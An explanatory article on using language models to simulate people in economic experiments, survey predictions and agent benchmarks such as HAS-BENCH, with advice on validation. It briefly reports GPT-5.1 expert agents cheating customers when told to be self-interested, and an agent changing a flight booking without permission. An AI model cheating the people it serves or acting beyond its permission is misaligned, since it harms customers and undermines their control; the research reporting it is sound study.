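| Prices (minor, major) | Expert's profit (minor, major) | What the expert does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 1, 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 4, 6 | 2, 0 | Always provides the minor treatment | 1 |

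Both pairs of prices average 5, but the customer should accept the first and reject the second. In theory, competition leads experts to charge 3 and 7, and verification solves the problem.

GPT-5.1 customers looked at how low the prices were and largely ignored the profit margins, so experts could exploit them. People also struggle with the reasoning in these markets, but the resulting markets were different:

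| Feature | GPT-5.1 markets compared with human markets |
|---|---|
| Making experts liable for solving the problem | Works in both |
| Customers who enter the market | Many more |
| Prices | Lower |
| Distribution of customers among experts | Much more concentrated on a few |
| Cheating | More polarised |
| Effects of verification and reputation | Less consistent, often reversed |
| Division of the gains | More for customers, less for experts |

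A regulator who used the GPT-5.1 markets to predict human behaviour would be right about liability but could be wrong about whether verification or reputation helps. Liability may be easier to predict because it forces experts to solve the problem, so customers don't have to work out whom to trust.

The experts' instructions had a large effect too. Experts given no objective, or told to be self-interested, tried to cheat. Those told to care about fairness or the total gain rarely tried to cheat in single-round markets. Only human data can show which instructions produce realistic behaviour. Erlei and Meub also told the agents that all other players were AI agents, so their study doesn't test how well GPT-5.1 could imitate a human market if asked.

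### Predicting the results of 70 experiments

Language models have done much better at predicting the results of survey experiments. The economist Steve Bickley discusses a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and co-authors, which covers 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. A typical experiment might test whether a message makes people more willing to get vaccinated.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict how messages affect people's answers to survey questions. They gave the model the message, the survey question and a description of an imaginary respondent, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents, with and without the message, and took the difference between the two average answers as the predicted effect. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language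 Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

Ashokkumar and co-authors found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, which suggests that it was not simply remembering published results. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

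The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error, since predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. The predictions can therefore still help researchers choose the most promising of several messages. They are less suitable for deciding how many people to recruit, one of the uses suggested in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*. The required sample is proportional to 1/effect², so researchers who expect twice the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

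### From an average effect to a person's behaviour

In a survey experiment, a respondent reads a message and answers once. The message's effect is the difference between the average answers with and without it, so an error that is the same in both, such as simulated respondents answering one point too high, doesn't change the predicted effect. In a conversation, the same kind of error changes what happens next. For example, a simulated customer who reveals too much in the first message lets the agent skip several questions it would have to ask a real customer.

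An average also doesn't show whether the same people make the same choice every time. Suppose 60% of people always charge a high price and 40% always undercut. Stand-ins that each have a 60% chance of charging the high price in every round would produce the same average. But if each seller faces an algorithm that keeps its price high until the seller undercuts it, then after ten rounds the algorithm's price will still be high for 60% of the people but only 0.6% of the stand-ins (0.6¹⁰). People in the Tokyo road experiment had such stable habits, whereas the AI agents barely differed from each other.

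In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared each person with a language model stand-in. Forty people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, and a language model given each person's persona then repeated the tasks as that person's "digital twin". The twins took about as many turns as the people and usually made the same decision about whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), though such a score is easy to achieve if nearly everyone buys something. The twins' sequences of actions had little in common with the people's, with a similarity below 0.2, and only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart.

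The twins also gave more reserved ratings of their own satisfaction than people did, whereas the simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study generally assessed the agent too generously. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a newer study in which digital twins also failed to reproduce the views of the people they represented.

Developers often need to know only which of two agents is better. If a simulator overestimates both by the same amount, it will still rank them correctly, just as GPT-4 could rank messages while exaggerating their effects. Neither customer-service study can show whether this happens, because each paired people with only one agent. In the Overcooked tests, the order of the agents changed when people replaced the human proxy.

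### A benchmark with adjustable human participation

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how people take part in a system that also contains AI agents. The benchmark has 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. A language model simulates the people in its experiments, and that model is GPT-4.1 unless the paper states otherwise. Real people only checked a sample of the scenarios, so this is an AI-only evaluation.

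The benchmark defines five levels of participation, from an agent working alone to a person leading throughout. It also separates three things a person can do: answer questions before the agent acts, comment on its intermediate results, and approve or block its actions. In one task, a passenger wants to move to the cheapest economy flights the following day. An agent working alone changed the booking without permission and left it in business class. When the agent worked as the person's equal partner, it asked about the cabin, got permission and succeeded.

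The table shows how much the success rate changed when agents worked as equal partners instead of alone, averaged over the six kinds of task:

| Model running the agent | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 |

The two models that gained most belong to the same family as the model simulating the person, and GPT-4.1 was also the default judge. They may be better at using human input, or they may work well with a partner that communicates the way they do. Some of the improvement comes from the design of the tasks, because the simulated person has information that the agent needs. Real people would have it too, but they might not provide it as readily.

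More participation by the simulated person wasn't always better. Wu and colleagues also tested a human-led condition in coding and research, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, in which the simulated person supplied prepared information once, at a fixed point. Compared with equal partnership, this condition solved 27 additional tasks but failed 13 that the agent had previously completed. The results might differ with a real person, who could choose a better or worse moment to supply the information.

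The simulated person's persona mattered most in bargaining, where the highest and lowest success rates across three personas differed by 63 percentage points. In the three customer-service areas, the difference was less than 7 points. A bargaining result from a single persona is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do with people in general.

Some findings probably depend less on how realistically the model simulates a person. When the simulated person could only approve or block actions, the agent never took a protected action without permission. The agent avoided doing this in 51% of the tasks when the person could only answer questions, and in 54% when the person could only comment. An approval requirement should have a similar effect with real people, although they might approve actions without reading them.

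### Validating a simulation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations of social groups built from language models. Many studies relied on face validity, meaning that the behaviour looked plausible. This is weak evidence because language models learn to produce plausible text. Larooij and Törnberg instead assess operational validity, which is whether the results are accurate enough for the simulation's stated purpose.

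Evaluators who use language models as stand-ins for people should first state the simulation's purpose, then choose human data that match it. A simulation meant to predict average prices needs different data from one meant to predict who will undercut whom. If the simulated people will deal with AI agents, the data should include people who have dealt with them. A simulated group should be compared with whole human groups.

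Larooij and Törnberg also describe problems that make language models hard to validate. The studies above suggest ways to check for some of them:

| Problem | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The model may repeat published findings from its training data | Use human results that were not public when its training data ended |
| The same prompt can give different results | Repeat the simulation and report the spread |
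| The model may stereotype or misrepresent groups | Compare it with people from each group separately |
| The result may depend on the particular model | Use several models to play the people |

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers who test agents with a simulator improve it using one set of human conversations, then test it on different users and tasks. Developers can then compare many agents in simulation and have people complete a smaller set of tasks, which should cover every subject area and include easy and difficult cases. The final report should state whether the agents ranked the same with people as in simulation, and should list behaviour, task success and ratings separately.

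Developers can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka favour using model predictions alongside human data rather than in place of it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 76% of all tasks in simulation. In a random sample of 40 of these tasks, it succeeds in 74% with the simulator and 60% with people. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 76% gives a corrected estimate of 62% for all tasks. With one person per task, the human figure alone has a standard error of about 8 points, so developers would need a much larger sample to distinguish agents whose success rates differ by a few points.
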